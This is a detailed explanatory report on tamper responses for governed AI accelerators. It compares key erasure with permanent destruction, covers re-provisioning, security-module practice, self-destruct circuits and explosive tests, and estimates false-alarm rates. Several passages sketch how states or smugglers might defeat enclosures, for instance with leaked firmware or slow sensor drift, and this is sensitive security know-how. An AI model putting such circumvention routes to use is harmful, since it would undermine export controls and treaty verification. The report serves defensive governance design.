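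After a breach, even the manufacturer can't derive the old key from the damaged enclosure. A repair therefore requires fitting a new enclosure, measuring its fingerprint and encrypting new secrets with the new key. Any data whose only copy was encrypted with the old key is lost.

### What the standards require

The main standards for cryptographic hardware already call for erasure. The current American standard is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), or FIPS 140-3. Its technical requirements come from the 2012 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which has the same four security levels.

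According to AMD's summary of the physical requirements, Level 2 calls for tamper evidence, and Level 3 adds a strong or hard enclosure with detection and response at removable covers and doors. When somebody opens one, the module should immediately erase all its unencrypted secrets. Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure. This matters for an AI accelerator because an owner with time and tools could cut through a wall instead of opening a door.

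The upper levels also cover attacks that leave the enclosure intact. A Level 3 module must either have features that protect it under abnormal operating conditions or pass rigorous tests under those conditions. A Level 4 module must have the protective features and defences against deliberately induced faults.

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the third edition of the international standard, replaced the 2012 text. It reworded the requirements, added some and removed others, so AMD's 2024 summary may not match every clause. It also warns that conformity isn't enough to ensure that a module is secure.

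The response AMD describes concerns secrets, so an accelerator could erase its unprotected keys as Level 4 requires and still run any workload that didn't need them. A regulator who wanted the chip to stop working would have to require that the erased secrets include the boot key, or add another response.

### What security modules do after tampering

IBM's modules erase their keys and disable themselves when something disturbs the sensor mesh, when temperature or voltage becomes extreme, or when both external and battery power fail. Smith and colleagues state that the shutdown is permanent except for diagnostic functions, which engineers can use to find out what triggered the response but not to recover any secrets. The manual also rules out repair.

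IBM (2021) explains why in the installation manual for the same hardware. The module can't operate without its device key, and there is no recovery once tampering "or accident" has erased it. The customer has to replace the module, even though its circuits may be undamaged. Erasing keys in IBM's design therefore permanently disables the module, which weakens the claim that zeroization necessarily spares the hardware.

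This outcome results from how IBM manages keys. Each module generates its device key in a secured factory, where IBM certifies it. IBM provides no way to replace a module's lost key. An older IBM design did allow factory repairs for other purposes. Its security policy, validated in 2005, describes emergency repair commands that worked only in IBM's factory vault and destroyed other secrets on the device. This shows that a manufacturer can prevent customers from using repair commands, but not that IBM restored cards after tampering.

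Thales, another maker of security modules, does let its modules return to service. Its *Tamper Events* describes two policies. With controlled recovery enabled, the module stops until a security officer clears the alarm and resets the module. With decommissioning enabled, the officer must also set the module up again and restore its contents from a backup.

Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* also describes two keys that the same module can destroy, with different consequences. Destroying one makes the module unavailable, but it can recover after a reboot. If the module destroys the key that encrypts its contents, they can be restored only from a backup. Three failed logins by the security officer are enough to trigger this second kind of loss.

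Thales' procedure would need changes to suit a governed chip, because the security officer who clears the alarm normally works for the module's owner. That works for a bank, which has good reason to investigate an attack on its own keys, but an AI developer that has opened an enclosure to escape a rule would rather clear the alarm and carry on. On a governed chip, someone who doesn't work for the owner would have to clear the alarm.

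These products also show that certification is separate from recoverability. IBM's module reached Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of the current standard. NIST's *Certificate #4079* now lists that validation as historical because of "sunsetting", so the change isn't evidence that anyone broke the module.

### Giving an inspected device new keys

No one has published a trial of re-provisioning on AI accelerators, but existing practice suggests how it could work. The process needs an inspector to establish what happened and an issuer to certify the new keys. One organisation could do both jobs, but separating them would make it harder for a bribed or careless employee to restore a compromised device.

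The inspector could work for a regulator, a treaty body or a repair centre that both sides trust. They would compare the device's serial number with a register, examine the enclosure and check the signed log against maintenance records and camera footage. If the enclosure is intact and the log shows that the cooling failed just before the alarm, the device is a good candidate for new keys.

A device that somebody has opened is harder to clear. O'Gara and colleagues note that malicious circuits become harder to find as chips grow more complex. An inspector may be able to show that someone breached the enclosure, but not that they changed nothing inside. If they did modify the chip, a new enclosure and key would give it a clean identity. The cautious rule is to restore the device only if nobody breached the enclosure, and otherwise to replace the parts an intruder could have reached or retire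 the device.

The issuer could follow much the same steps as a factory does for a new device:

1. Fit a new enclosure if the old one is damaged, install approved firmware and test the sensors.
2. Have the device generate a new attestation key internally, so that the private half never leaves it.
3. Sign a certificate for the public half and record it in the register beside the serial number.
4. Revoke the old certificate, then install a new boot key.

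The new key must not depend on the old one. Smith and colleagues cite a banking standard, ANSI X9.24-1, which requires users to stop using a compromised key and any keys derived from it, and forbids using the compromised key to create its replacement. For an accelerator, the issuer therefore can't send new secrets encrypted with a key that the intruder might have copied.

A device that has erased its identity can't prove remotely which device it is, so the issuer needs to have it physically present or receive it from the inspector through a secure chain of custody. The device also needs a way to recognise the issuer. It could keep the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can alter. A public key isn't secret, so the device doesn't have to erase it after an alarm.

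A repaired device may contain the same silicon as a compromised one, so the verifier has to tell them apart by their keys. Once an inspector clears the repaired device, it receives a certificate for a new key, and the verifier accepts that key's signatures. A compromised device has either no attestation key or an old one that the verifier rejects. To reject old keys, the verifier needs an up-to-date revocation list, especially if the GPU has a fused key that survived the alarm.

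Who issues the keys is also a political question between rival states. An American manufacturer has the equipment and knowledge to issue them, but a Chinese developer might fear that the manufacturer would withhold new keys during a dispute. An American regulator might object to a Chinese issuer. For the original device keys, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring manufacturing publish its own table of public keys, so that others can check whether the tables agree. The parties could do the same for replacement keys, and the device could reject a new boot key unless both sides had signed it.

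Any re-provisioning service also gives attackers a new target. Someone who steals the issuer's signing key, or bribes its staff, could certify compromised chips without defeating any sensors. IBM avoids that risk by offering no recovery, so a module erased by accident is lost. Thales accepts more of the risk so that its modules can be returned to service. Designers of a governed chip could reasonably follow either company, but erasing keys spares the hardware only if somebody is ready to inspect devices and issue new keys.

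### The smuggler who doesn't need attestation

The main objection to erasing keys is that many owners could manage without the erased keys. A smuggler might sell accelerators to a private data centre in a country under export controls, where the buyer wants to train its own models and has no customers asking for signed evidence. If opening the enclosure erases only the attestation key, the chip is nearly as useful to the buyer as before. The verifier learns that the device has stopped attesting, but may have no way to inspect or recover it.

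Erasing the boot key answers much of this objection, because the buyer may not care about attestation but still needs the chip to start. Existing chips already have part of the mechanism in Secure Boot, which prevents a chip from starting with unauthentic firmware. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as an extreme way of restricting a chip's use. A governed chip would also store its firmware in encrypted form and erase the key when a sensor detects tampering. If the response also forced a restart, the smuggled chip would stop working immediately.

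Erasing keys affects only smugglers who trigger the tamper alarm. If the chip runs normally wherever it is, a smuggler has no need to open the enclosure, so the boot key is never erased. Erasure therefore has to be paired with a restriction the smuggler wants to remove, such as a location check or an expiring licence. The smuggler must then either accept the restriction or risk losing the boot key, without which the chip won't start.

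Petrie and Aarne identify a more serious weakness, which is that erasing the key stops the chip only if the attacker can't get the information the key decrypts some other way. If every chip of a model uses the same firmware, an attacker might be able to use one unencrypted copy on all of them, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak that copy. The attacker would still have to make the chip accept the firmware without its boot key, but a state with physical access and a specialised laboratory might manage that.

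A leak would be less damaging if each chip needed different information to work. Petrie and Aarne mention tuned coefficients, the settings that adapt a chip's circuits to small manufacturing variations. If each chip needed its own coefficients and erased them along with the boot key, one leaked set wouldn't unlock the other chips. The attacker would have to repeat the tuning for every chip, which could be a substantial obstacle for a smuggler with a few hundred accelerators. A state that had obtained both the firmware and the tuning procedure could spread the effort over many thousands of chips, and it would then benefit from erasure having left the silicon undamaged.

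## The case for disabling the accelerator permanently

If a state gets around an erased boot key, it has a working accelerator with no remaining restrictions. Permanent disablement is meant to prevent this by making the accelerator unusable. Advocates propose it as a response to tampering, not as a punishment for breaking a rule about AI. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a processor inside the enclosure would enforce such rules by blocking forbidden workloads, without damaging the accelerator. The accelerator would destroy itself only if somebody tried to break that processor's control over it.

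*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a tamper alarm should wipe all secrets and also permanently disable the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. Since both sides would erase the keys, the dispute is about whether erasure alone is enough.

### Why erased keys may not be enough

Suppose two governments agree not to train a model above a certain size for the next five years. Each can use logs and seals to check that the other has complied so far, but not that it will keep complying. Petrie and Aarne argue that a promise about future use is credible only if the owner can't escape it later by physically disabling the system that enforces it.

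The owner also keeps the chip, so a state can attack accelerators in its own data centre for as long as they are worth using, whereas a burglar who steals a bank's security module may have to work quickly. Petrie and Aarne consider a state that openly breaks a treaty, assigns thousands of experts to find a flaw, and then exploits it across its entire fleet. If an accelerator has a working life of about three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, an attack that took a year to develop could still give the state up to two years of unrestricted use.

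Punishment may not stop such a state. Petrie and colleagues suggest AI could become so powerful that a single violation has irreversible consequences, or leaves nobody able to punish the violator. The hardware would then have to prevent the violation, because sanctions would come too late. This premise is probably the most open to dispute. Someone who expects the harm from a forbidden training run to build up slowly has less reason to want chips that destroy themselves.

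The last premise is that a state may be able to unlock a chip without the erased key, for example by using a leaked copy of the firmware. Ruining the silicon prevents this, because no working chip is left to unlock.

Permanent disablement also destroys a chip each time an attacker tries to open an enclosure and fails. If 10% of attempts succeed, an attacker has to open 160,000 enclosures to free 16,000 accelerators, the number Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. With key erasure alone, the attacker could keep the other 144,000 chips and wait for someone to leak the firmware. The deterrent weakens as the attacker improves, and at a 90% success rate the attacker would need to open only about 17,800 enclosures.

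The argument works only if the attacker can't get enough accelerators elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues warn that somebody could intercept accelerator chips before the factory joins them to their secure processors. They suggest pairing the two cryptographically, so that the accelerator can't run without its secure processor. Pairing wouldn't help against a state that manufactures its own unrestricted accelerators.

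### Three ways to ruin a chip

An attacker will probably cut the external power first, so the enclosure has to store the energy for the response. Petrie and Aarne describe three options but don't estimate how much energy any of them would need on a current accelerator.

One option is a **voltage surge**. Capacitors charge while the accelerator runs normally, then discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage its circuits can't withstand. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because it needs relatively simple extra circuits and no change to the main die, the silicon that does the computing. For scale, a chip that draws 1,200 watts uses 1.2 joules in a millisecond. A surge might need more or less energy than that, depending on where it enters the chip and how well the power circuits absorb it.

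The damage might also be uneven. An accelerator contains many copies of the same computing unit, and manufacturers already sell chips with some units switched off. The H100's die has 144 units, for example, but the fastest version uses only 132. A surge that destroyed a third of the units might leave a slower chip that still worked, unless it also destroyed something all the units needed.

Antifuses would allow more control over the damage. Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts open, and a high voltage permanently connects it. Petrie and colleagues propose spreading thousands or millions of one-time programmable bits through the GPU and changing components such as the multiplication circuits so that they stop working once the bits are set. Nearby capacitors would supply the energy. Petrie and Aarne call the approach highly effective, but a chipmaker would have to design it into the chip, so it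 can't protect existing accelerators.

The number of bits matters because a well-equipped laboratory might be able to repair a few of them. Suppose that each repair took an hour on a focused ion beam machine and that a chip needed 1,000 repairs. One chip would take about six weeks of continuous work, and 16,000 chips would occupy about 1,800 machines for a year. The repair time is hypothetical, but a state that could repair one chip might still be unable to repair enough of them for a training cluster.

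More bits also take longer to set. If each took 10 microseconds and the chip set them one at a time, a million would take ten seconds. Setting 10,000 at once would reduce this to a millisecond, but the capacitors would have to deliver a much larger current. A designer could ease the problem by having the chip first set the bits that stop it from working, then set the rest to make repair impractical.

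The third option is a **reactive material**, a thin layer on the chip that releases intense heat when a small electrical pulse ignites it. The material stores most of the energy, so the capacitor only has to supply the pulse. O'Gara and colleagues also mention research on acid and on expanding materials that shatter a chip.

Engineers have built a working device that uses reactive materials to destroy memory chips, though Petrie and Aarne call such materials more experimental. *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* describes an add-on that can sit on any chip without special chip design. It breaks up the component in less than a millisecond, and the whole response takes a few milliseconds from detecting an intrusion. An accelerator is larger and much hotter than a memory chip, so the result doesn't show how the material would behave after years next to a 1,200-watt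 processor.

| Method | Retrofit | Speed | Stored energy | What an attacker might salvage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage surge | Promising, with extra circuits outside the main die | Potentially milliseconds or less | Capacitors must supply all of it | Memory, circuit board and any computing units the surge missed |
| Antifuses | Not possible | Depends on how many bits the chip sets at once | Nearby capacitors, with a higher peak current for a faster response | Memory, circuit board and a largely intact die to study |
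| Reactive material | Possible as an add-on | Under a millisecond for a memory chip | Mostly in the material, plus a small pulse | Circuit board, and any memory outside the area of damage |

The memory in a disabled accelerator could still be worth salvaging. Petrie and Aarne note that high-bandwidth memory is difficult to manufacture and that all leading accelerators need it, so a buyer under export controls might want it even from a ruined accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues point to reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI use in data centres. Memory in an advanced accelerator would probably be harder to remove, because it sits in the same package as the processor. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that components compare identifiers and stop working in a new combination, but this only works if the memory has the circuitry to do so.

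### The Vermont circuit

Researchers from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell have tested a form of electrical self-destruction on a modern chip. *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler et al., 2024), presented at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in February 2024, describes an on-chip physically unclonable function that can destroy the source of its own key.

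Harper's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* describes two ways the circuit can destroy itself. Both raise the voltage on the lines connected to the key. One causes electromigration, where current pushes metal atoms out of place until a connection breaks. The other applies 2.5 volts to transistors designed for less than one volt, which quickly breaks down their insulation and causes short circuits. The team demonstrated the circuit on a test chip made with a 3-nanometre process, one of the most advanced in production at the time.

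The paper's full title gives an error rate of about one wrong bit in 29,000. This rate measures how consistently the undamaged circuit reproduces its key, not how reliably the circuit destroys itself. If errors were independent, about one in 110 readings of a 256-bit key would contain an error before correction.

Eric Hunt-Schroeder, who led the work, told the Vermont newspaper Seven Days that the damage happens inside the chip, without a cloud of smoke. The newspaper reported that tampering with the chip's metal case could trigger the damage. By October 2024 the researchers had applied for a patent but didn't know how or when they would bring the technology to market.

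The circuit is good evidence that a modern chip can damage itself electrically, but it destroys encryption keys rather than an accelerator, as the title of Marvell's post *self destructing encryption keys and static and dynamic entropy in one chip* makes clear. The post also describes a related circuit that can replace a compromised key so that the customer can continue using the chip.

If an accelerator derived its boot key from the Vermont circuit, destroying the circuit would make the loss of that key permanent. But the processor would be undamaged, and a state that found a way to start it without the key could still use it. Disabling the processor would require the same kind of damage to circuits that all its computing units need. The test chip doesn't show how much energy that would take.

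### Destroying real GPUs

Mehmet argued in a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, listed in the conference programme under the name Florentine F, that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than zeroization, because an adversary with enough time can image a chip, modify it and extract its secrets, but has much less to work on if the chip is in fragments. In *Nanothermite based anti-tamping technology*, Sevely, Souleille and colleagues similarly conclude that a device under attack needs irreversible destruction as a last resort, because existing protections, though effective, can be cracked or bypassed.

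The talk reported eight tests on the Nvidia P100, a GPU from 2016. Four destroyed or shattered the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The results look weaker for the commercial detonator that the talk recommends. Only two of the six tests that used one pulverised the chip. The other two successes used different explosives.

The talk attributes success to correct positioning, and the results are consistent with that. But it also calls the approach suitable for immediate deployment, which the tests don't support. Each arrangement was tested only once. Even eight successes in eight tests would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 31%. To show that an arrangement fails less than 1% of the time, an engineer would need about 300 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to use current hardware, since a B200 has two large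 processor dies and the P100 has one.

Destruction may give a stronger guarantee than zeroization when it works, but zeroization is easier to test. A factory can load dummy keys into every device, trigger the response, check that the keys are gone and then install the real ones. With a destructive response, the factory can still test the sensors and trigger circuit on every device, but it can test the destructive step only on a sample of chips, because the test destroys them.

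### Technicians, shipping and repairs

Explosives would also be a new danger to data-centre workers. In the BSides tests, licensed specialists handled them. The talk lists what an operator would still need, including storage permits, safe installation procedures, staff training, containment and a way to dispose of protected hardware. It describes a sealed unit that people could handle and transport without a licence as future work.

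Car airbags suggest that people can work safely near small pyrotechnic charges, since mechanics routinely work around airbags, which often contain such charges. But an airbag fires in a crash, whereas a tamper response fires when somebody opens the enclosure. That person's hands may be right next to the charge, and the person may be a technician who followed the wrong procedure. The talk therefore calls for containment that protects people even during a deliberate attack.

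Reactive materials pose a smaller version of the same problem. The French national research agency (ANR) lists a project to develop the memory-chip device further within 30 months. To make the device safer, the project includes replacing an unstable ingredient and checking that the material stays stable throughout manufacturing. It also includes measuring the fragments left behind, because their size affects what an attacker could recover.

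Petrie and colleagues prefer methods that don't introduce significant new safety hazards, are easy to manufacture and are hard for an adversary to disable. Antifuses and surges are safer than explosives because the damage can stay inside the chip. Technicians would still have to handle charged capacitors carefully, as they already do with ordinary power supplies.

Shipping poses another problem. If the manufacturer disarms the tamper response before shipment, the accelerator is unprotected while smugglers may be trying to divert it. If the response stays armed, its sensors need power for the whole journey. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a continuous power supply, which they compare to refrigerating goods in transit. An armed response would also have to tolerate rough handling, and a version containing explosives or reactive material would have to meet the dangerous goods rules of every country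 it passed through.

Repairs become harder even if the response is never triggered. For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody be able to open an enclosure after it leaves the factory. They suggest putting spare accelerators inside so the system can tolerate a few failures, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. They expect this to be easier in a system like Nvidia's NVL72, where accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of processors, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others.

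A warranty would have to cover an accelerator designed to destroy itself when it detects tampering. Manufacturers normally examine a failed part to decide whether a defect or the customer caused the failure, but a surge that disables the chip could also destroy the evidence. The enclosure should therefore keep its signed log in a separate component that survives the surge. The contract would also have to specify who pays if the log is inconclusive, because a false alarm would permanently disable a working accelerator.

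### When the response comes too late

An attacker who knows that the chip can destroy itself will try to disable the sensors, the trigger or the stored energy first. Petrie and colleagues propose that losing power should trigger the response, so that removing the battery would destroy the chip. However, a flat battery would destroy it too. Petrie and Aarne would also let several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker couldn't prevent it by defeating just one.

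O'Gara and colleagues go further and suggest making protective systems check and trigger one another, so that an attacker can't take the design apart and study each defence separately. But more triggers mean more ways for an accidental fault to destroy an accelerator, so a designer has to limit how many to include.

Experts have become less confident that the best enclosures can stop a state. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether state attackers could compromise these enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought they probably could. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for more research before anyone puts more confidence in tamper protection for AI hardware.

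These doubts apply to erasure as well, since a sensor that misses the attack triggers neither response. If the sensor does fire, erasure is faster. IBM claims that its security module erases its secrets in 100 nanoseconds, whereas the reactive device needs up to a millisecond to destroy a memory chip. A governed chip could use both, erasing its keys first and then ruining the silicon. If the destructive step failed, the chip would still lack its keys. An owner might also reasonably ask for this order because it prevents an intruder from copying a key before the silicon is destroyed.

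### Use control on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for making valuable hardware useless in the wrong hands. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed in NATO countries. Later versions lock out the user or disable the weapon after a limited number of wrong codes, so that someone who seizes a weapon can't try every code.

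Some American weapons have features closer to a tamper response. Command disablement lets authorised personnel ruin essential components without an explosion, for instance if enemy troops are about to capture the weapon. The Defense Department has also publicly described an "active protection system" that senses unauthorised access to critical components and automatically damages or destroys them, much like the response Petrie and Aarne propose for an accelerator.

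The precedent shows that a government can accept hardware that disables itself when the alternative is bad enough. It is weaker evidence of whether AI companies or rival states would accept it. The American military wants these controls on its own weapons to protect them from thieves, terrorists and rogue personnel. A governed chip would instead restrict the owner who paid for it and who would also have to house, power and maintain the mechanism.

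Conditions are also much easier for nuclear weapons. The United States has roughly 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, which specialists guard and service. A single AI company may run hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which work at high temperatures for months and need frequent repairs. A failure rate that specialists could manage in a weapons stockpile might be unacceptable in a data centre.

Governments classify the details of nuclear use control, which makes it harder for an attacker to plan around them. Petrie and colleagues, by contrast, want the hardware for an AI treaty to be open source and auditable, so that each side can check for hidden means of spying or sabotage, including a way for an enemy to trigger disablement. An attacker could study the same published design, so the chip's protection would have to work even if the attacker knew how it was built.

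An accelerator is easier to protect than a nuclear weapon in one respect. A disabled weapon still contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a capable thief might use in another weapon, while a thoroughly ruined processor leaves little of value except the parts around it. But a nuclear lock may only need to hold until troops recover the weapon, which the military can then repair. If a state has seized the accelerators in its own data centres, probably nobody will recover them, so the damage has to last until the chips are obsolete.

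## How often the sensors would raise a false alarm

An accelerator that disables itself is lost even if the alarm was false. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts could interfere with training, and that even a low rate per chip could cause trouble in a cluster of thousands. Petrie and Aarne include infrequent false positives among their 25 design goals. These are judgements, because nobody has yet run this hardware at scale. Any estimate therefore has to draw on security modules, ordinary data-centre faults and some physics.

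Suppose each accelerator has its own enclosure, and each enclosure raises a false alarm once in 1,000 years of service on average. A fleet of 100,000 would have 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week. A 54-day training run on 16,000 accelerators, like Meta's for Llama 3, would have 2.4 on average and less than a 10% chance of finishing without one. If the rate were one in 10,000 years, that chance would rise to about 79%.

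Showing that a rate is this low would also take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident of fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 enclosure-years, an engineer would need about 3,000 enclosure-years without a false alarm. Testing 12,000 enclosures for three months would provide that total, but it would reveal little about the effects of ageing.

Larger enclosures don't avoid the problem of false alarms. If one enclosure holds 72 accelerators, a fleet needs far fewer enclosures, but each alarm affects all 72. A rack-sized enclosure also has more wall to monitor and more parts inside that need repair, so it would probably raise more alarms than a small one.

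### What security modules tolerate

Manuals for hardware security modules show which innocent conditions can set off tamper sensors. IBM's (2021) security policy for its 4769 module divides alarms into two classes. A "hard tamper" erases the module's secrets and permanently disables it. A "soft tamper" holds the module in reset until conditions return to normal, without erasing anything.

Thales' *Security in Operation* similarly says that the company's Luna PCIe module logs a warning that clears by itself for mild temperature or voltage problems, and halts for worse ones. The edition for Thales' USB module gives exact thresholds.

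| Condition | IBM 4769 | Thales Luna USB HSM 7 | Thales Luna PCIe HSM 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Resets above 83 °C, erases its keys above 90 °C | Recoverable alarm at 70 °C | Warns if mild, otherwise halts |
| Cold | Resets below 0 °C, erases its keys below −38 °C | Recoverable alarm at 0 °C | Warns if mild, otherwise halts |
| Voltage on the 5-volt supply | Resets below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V, erases its keys above 6.28 V | Halts at 3.9 V, recoverable alarm at 5.71 V | Warns if mild, otherwise halts |
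| Flat battery | Erases its keys | Keeps its keys but loses the time | Halts and loses its contents |
| Physical intrusion | Erases its keys if the mesh breaks or short-circuits | Relies on a layer of epoxy | Halts if somebody removes the card or opens a chassis fitted with a switch |

The temperature thresholds have tolerances of two or three degrees. They apply to the temperature at the module's own sensors, which can be much warmer than the surrounding air. IBM (2021) limits the air temperature around a working card to between 5 and 40 °C in its installation manual.

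In these designs, the owner can usually reverse the response to a moderate temperature or voltage fault, but not the response to a broken mesh or, in two of the three modules, a flat battery. IBM has kept the permanent response in its newer module. IBM's *4770 Data Sheet* describes protection that is active from manufacture and permanently disables the module when it detects tampering.

Thales also lets customers configure the PCIe module to send a warning and keep its data accessible, but advises against it. An accelerator that only reports tampering would behave much like a module with that setting.

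### From the factory to the rack

IBM's policy lists no shock or vibration sensor, so a knock can cause a false alarm only by disturbing something else, such as the mesh or a battery contact. In the installation manual, IBM tells customers to protect the card against vibration, hard blows, crushing, bending and piercing, but warns that this doesn't guarantee the card or its data will arrive unharmed.

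An accelerator enclosure would have more parts that could shift in transit. A heavy heat sink might flex a circuit board and strain the mesh connections. If the enclosure used radio waves to detect intrusion, a cable moving a few millimetres might change the reflections. A designer could measure a new baseline on arrival, but would then need another way to check that nobody had opened the enclosure on the journey.

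The manual for IBM's module allows shipping at temperatures down to −34 °C, but some modules could erase their keys at −35 °C because the policy sets the erasure threshold at −38 °C, give or take 3 °C. IBM packs the card with foam and bags of gel that slow changes in temperature, and it recommends similar packing for a card that will travel in an aircraft hold or sit in a parked vehicle.

A designer can't simply ignore cold, because memory chips retain data longer when cold, and an attacker might freeze a module to read its keys after cutting the power. IBM does seem to have found some room to improve on an older card. Its page for that card, *PCI-X Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4764; CCIN 4764)*, gives a minimum shipping temperature of −15 °C and warns that going outside the limits can activate the tamper sensors and permanently disable the card.

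A full rack of accelerators weighs more than a tonne, so it cools much more slowly than a small card. But it's harder to pack in gel, and a long delay at a freezing airport could still cool it enough to set off the alarm. The shipper might need a heated container with a temperature record that the verifier could check after an alarm.

Security scans could also cause false alarms. According to IBM's manual, its card has no X-ray tamper sensor for an airport or customs scan to set off. But the radiation sensors that Petrie and Aarne suggest for accelerator enclosures would have to tolerate cargo scanners, or the shipper would have to arrange an exemption from scanning.

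### Heat around a kilowatt chip

IBM's temperature limits are hard to apply to accelerators. IBM's 4769 draws at most about 23 watts, whereas an Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts. Data-centre GPUs commonly run above 70 °C under load, so a sensor close to the silicon with IBM's 83 °C reset threshold would have little margin in normal use. A sensor on the enclosure wall would have more margin but would respond more slowly to an attack on the chip itself.

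The rate of temperature change is probably a bigger problem. IBM's policy treats an unreasonable rate of change as a hard tamper, and Petrie and Aarne also propose measuring it. If the coolant stopped flowing and all the heat from a 1,200-watt chip went into a cooling plate containing half a kilogram of copper, the plate would warm by about 6 °C per second. IBM's card would warm the same plate by about 0.1 °C per second. A rate limit that suits IBM's card could therefore raise a false alarm whenever an accelerator had a cooling fault.

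Normal work can also change the chip's temperature quickly. An accelerator uses less power and cools while it waits for data from the rest of the cluster, then heats up again when the computation resumes. To avoid false alarms, the tamper logic could compare the temperature with the chip's power draw and the coolant flow. But those measurements would have to come from inside the enclosure, since an owner who controlled them could make an attack look like normal processor activity.

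Liquid cooling could disturb other sensors too. Water strongly affects an electric field, so a small leak or condensation near a capacitive mesh could change its reading even if the mesh is intact. Petrie and Aarne suggest using radio waves to check the shape of the metallised foam in the cooling path, but dust or bubbles in the foam might alter the signal enough to look like an intrusion.

### Power cuts and flat batteries

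A power cut doesn't have to cause an alarm. Thales Trusted Cyber Technologies' *Luna T7 Cryptographic Module Security Policy* states that the module can return to operation after losing power, without compromising its functions or stored data. IBM's module resets if its 5-volt supply falls below 4.76 volts, but it doesn't erase its stored secrets. If an accelerator did the same, a voltage dip would interrupt a training run, but the accelerator wouldn't need new keys afterwards.

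Flat batteries are more dangerous. The 4769 gives a low-battery warning at 2.75 volts and erases its keys below 2.4 volts, according to the policy. The installation manual lists the batteries as dead at 2.0 volts. Either way, somebody has to act on the warning in time, even for devices in a warehouse that nobody may be checking.

Replacing a battery is also risky. On the 4769, a technician has to remove the card, power it through a USB cable, and insert two new coin cells the right way round. If the USB power fails during the replacement, the card erases its keys. On the older 4764, touching the battery circuit with a metal tool could short it and permanently disable the card.

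Suppose a fleet has 100,000 enclosures and each needs new batteries every five years, so technicians replace the batteries in 20,000 of them a year. If they accidentally set off the tamper sensors once in every 1,000 replacements, they would cause 20 false alarms a year. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that routine maintenance could cause regular false alarms.

An accelerator's heat makes the problem harder, since batteries usually age faster when warm. Petrie and Aarne allow the battery to be inside or outside the enclosure. A battery outside would stay cooler and be easier to replace, but an attacker could also reach it.

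Thales avoids the problem in its USB module, where the battery only runs the clock and should outlast the device. If the battery fails, the keys aren't affected. The tradeoff is that the module detects tampering only when it has power. The rest of the time, it relies on its epoxy and access controls, which is a serious weakness if the owner can unplug it and work on it for months.

### Repairs and ageing

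Technicians could cause many false alarms during routine work. Thales' *Verifying the Integrity of Your Shipment* explains that static electricity, a short between exposed pins or loose wiring can make the Luna PCIe module register an open chassis. The same faults can trigger its decommission function, which erases its contents. Thales tells anyone handling the card to wear an earthed wrist strap and recommends fans that blow ionised air over the workbench.

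In 2026, Thales began fitting protective plugs over these pins and covering the other ends with silicone. It presumably considered accidental triggers common enough to justify a hardware change, although the page gives no count. It also strongly recommends that customers who don't use the decommission input switch it off. The owner of a governed chip couldn't have that option, because an owner who wanted to tamper with the chip would switch the input off first.

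Removing a part can also cause an alarm. The Luna T7 treats removal from its slot as tampering even when the power is off. It then erases two keys and halts, though someone can reset it and return it to service. A data centre that repairs accelerators every day would need a maintenance mode, in which an authorised person tells the enclosure what work is planned. The mode would have to apply only to the necessary sensors and last only a short time, since an attacker could exploit it too.

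False alarms caused by ageing are harder to schedule around. When it warms by 30 °C, an aluminium panel one metre long grows by about 0.7 millimetres, and one as long as IBM's 17-centimetre card grows by about 0.1 millimetres. If the conductors in the mesh and the material around them expand by different amounts, every heating cycle strains the connections between them. After enough cycles a conductor may crack, which is hard to distinguish from a cut using the sensor's readings.

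Sensors can also drift without breaking. The enclosure could adjust its baseline every day to follow the drift, which would prevent many false alarms in old devices. But an attacker might then make changes slowly enough for the baseline to follow them. A limit on the total adjustment would reduce this risk, but enclosures that had aged more than expected would then have to be inspected or retired.

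### What failure counts can show

Manuals list what triggers an alarm but not how often alarms occur. Calculating the rate of false alarms in the field would require the number of false alarms, the number of devices in service and how long they had been in service. A repair depot could count the payment terminals locked by their tamper sensors, but it would have to subtract those that somebody had really attacked, and it would still lack the other two figures.

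Even a reliable false-alarm rate from another device would apply only partly to AI chips. Payment terminals would tell us most about drops, static and flat batteries, because shop staff handle them constantly and many models keep their keys in battery-backed memory. Electricity meters are a better guide to ageing, since they can stay in place for a decade or more, and electronic seals on shipping containers are exposed to cold and vibration in transit. Unlike some AI chips, none of these devices produces anything close to a kilowatt of heat or needs liquid cooling.

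The Llama 3 run gives a rough comparison from real accelerators. Meta attributed six of the unexpected interruptions to the GPUs' thermal interfaces or temperature sensors, and three to power supplies. The run amounted to about 2,400 accelerator-years, so these nine faults work out to roughly 0.4% per accelerator per year. If every such fault also set off a tamper alarm, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have nearly 400 false alarms a year.

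The true figure could be much lower, because many such faults wouldn't reach a tamper threshold. It could also be higher, because Meta's machines had no secure enclosures, and so no meshes, tamper batteries or lid switches to fail. The comparison suggests that a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 years would be ambitious, because the tamper system would have to raise false alarms about 40 times less often than the accelerator's own cooling and power parts interrupted training.

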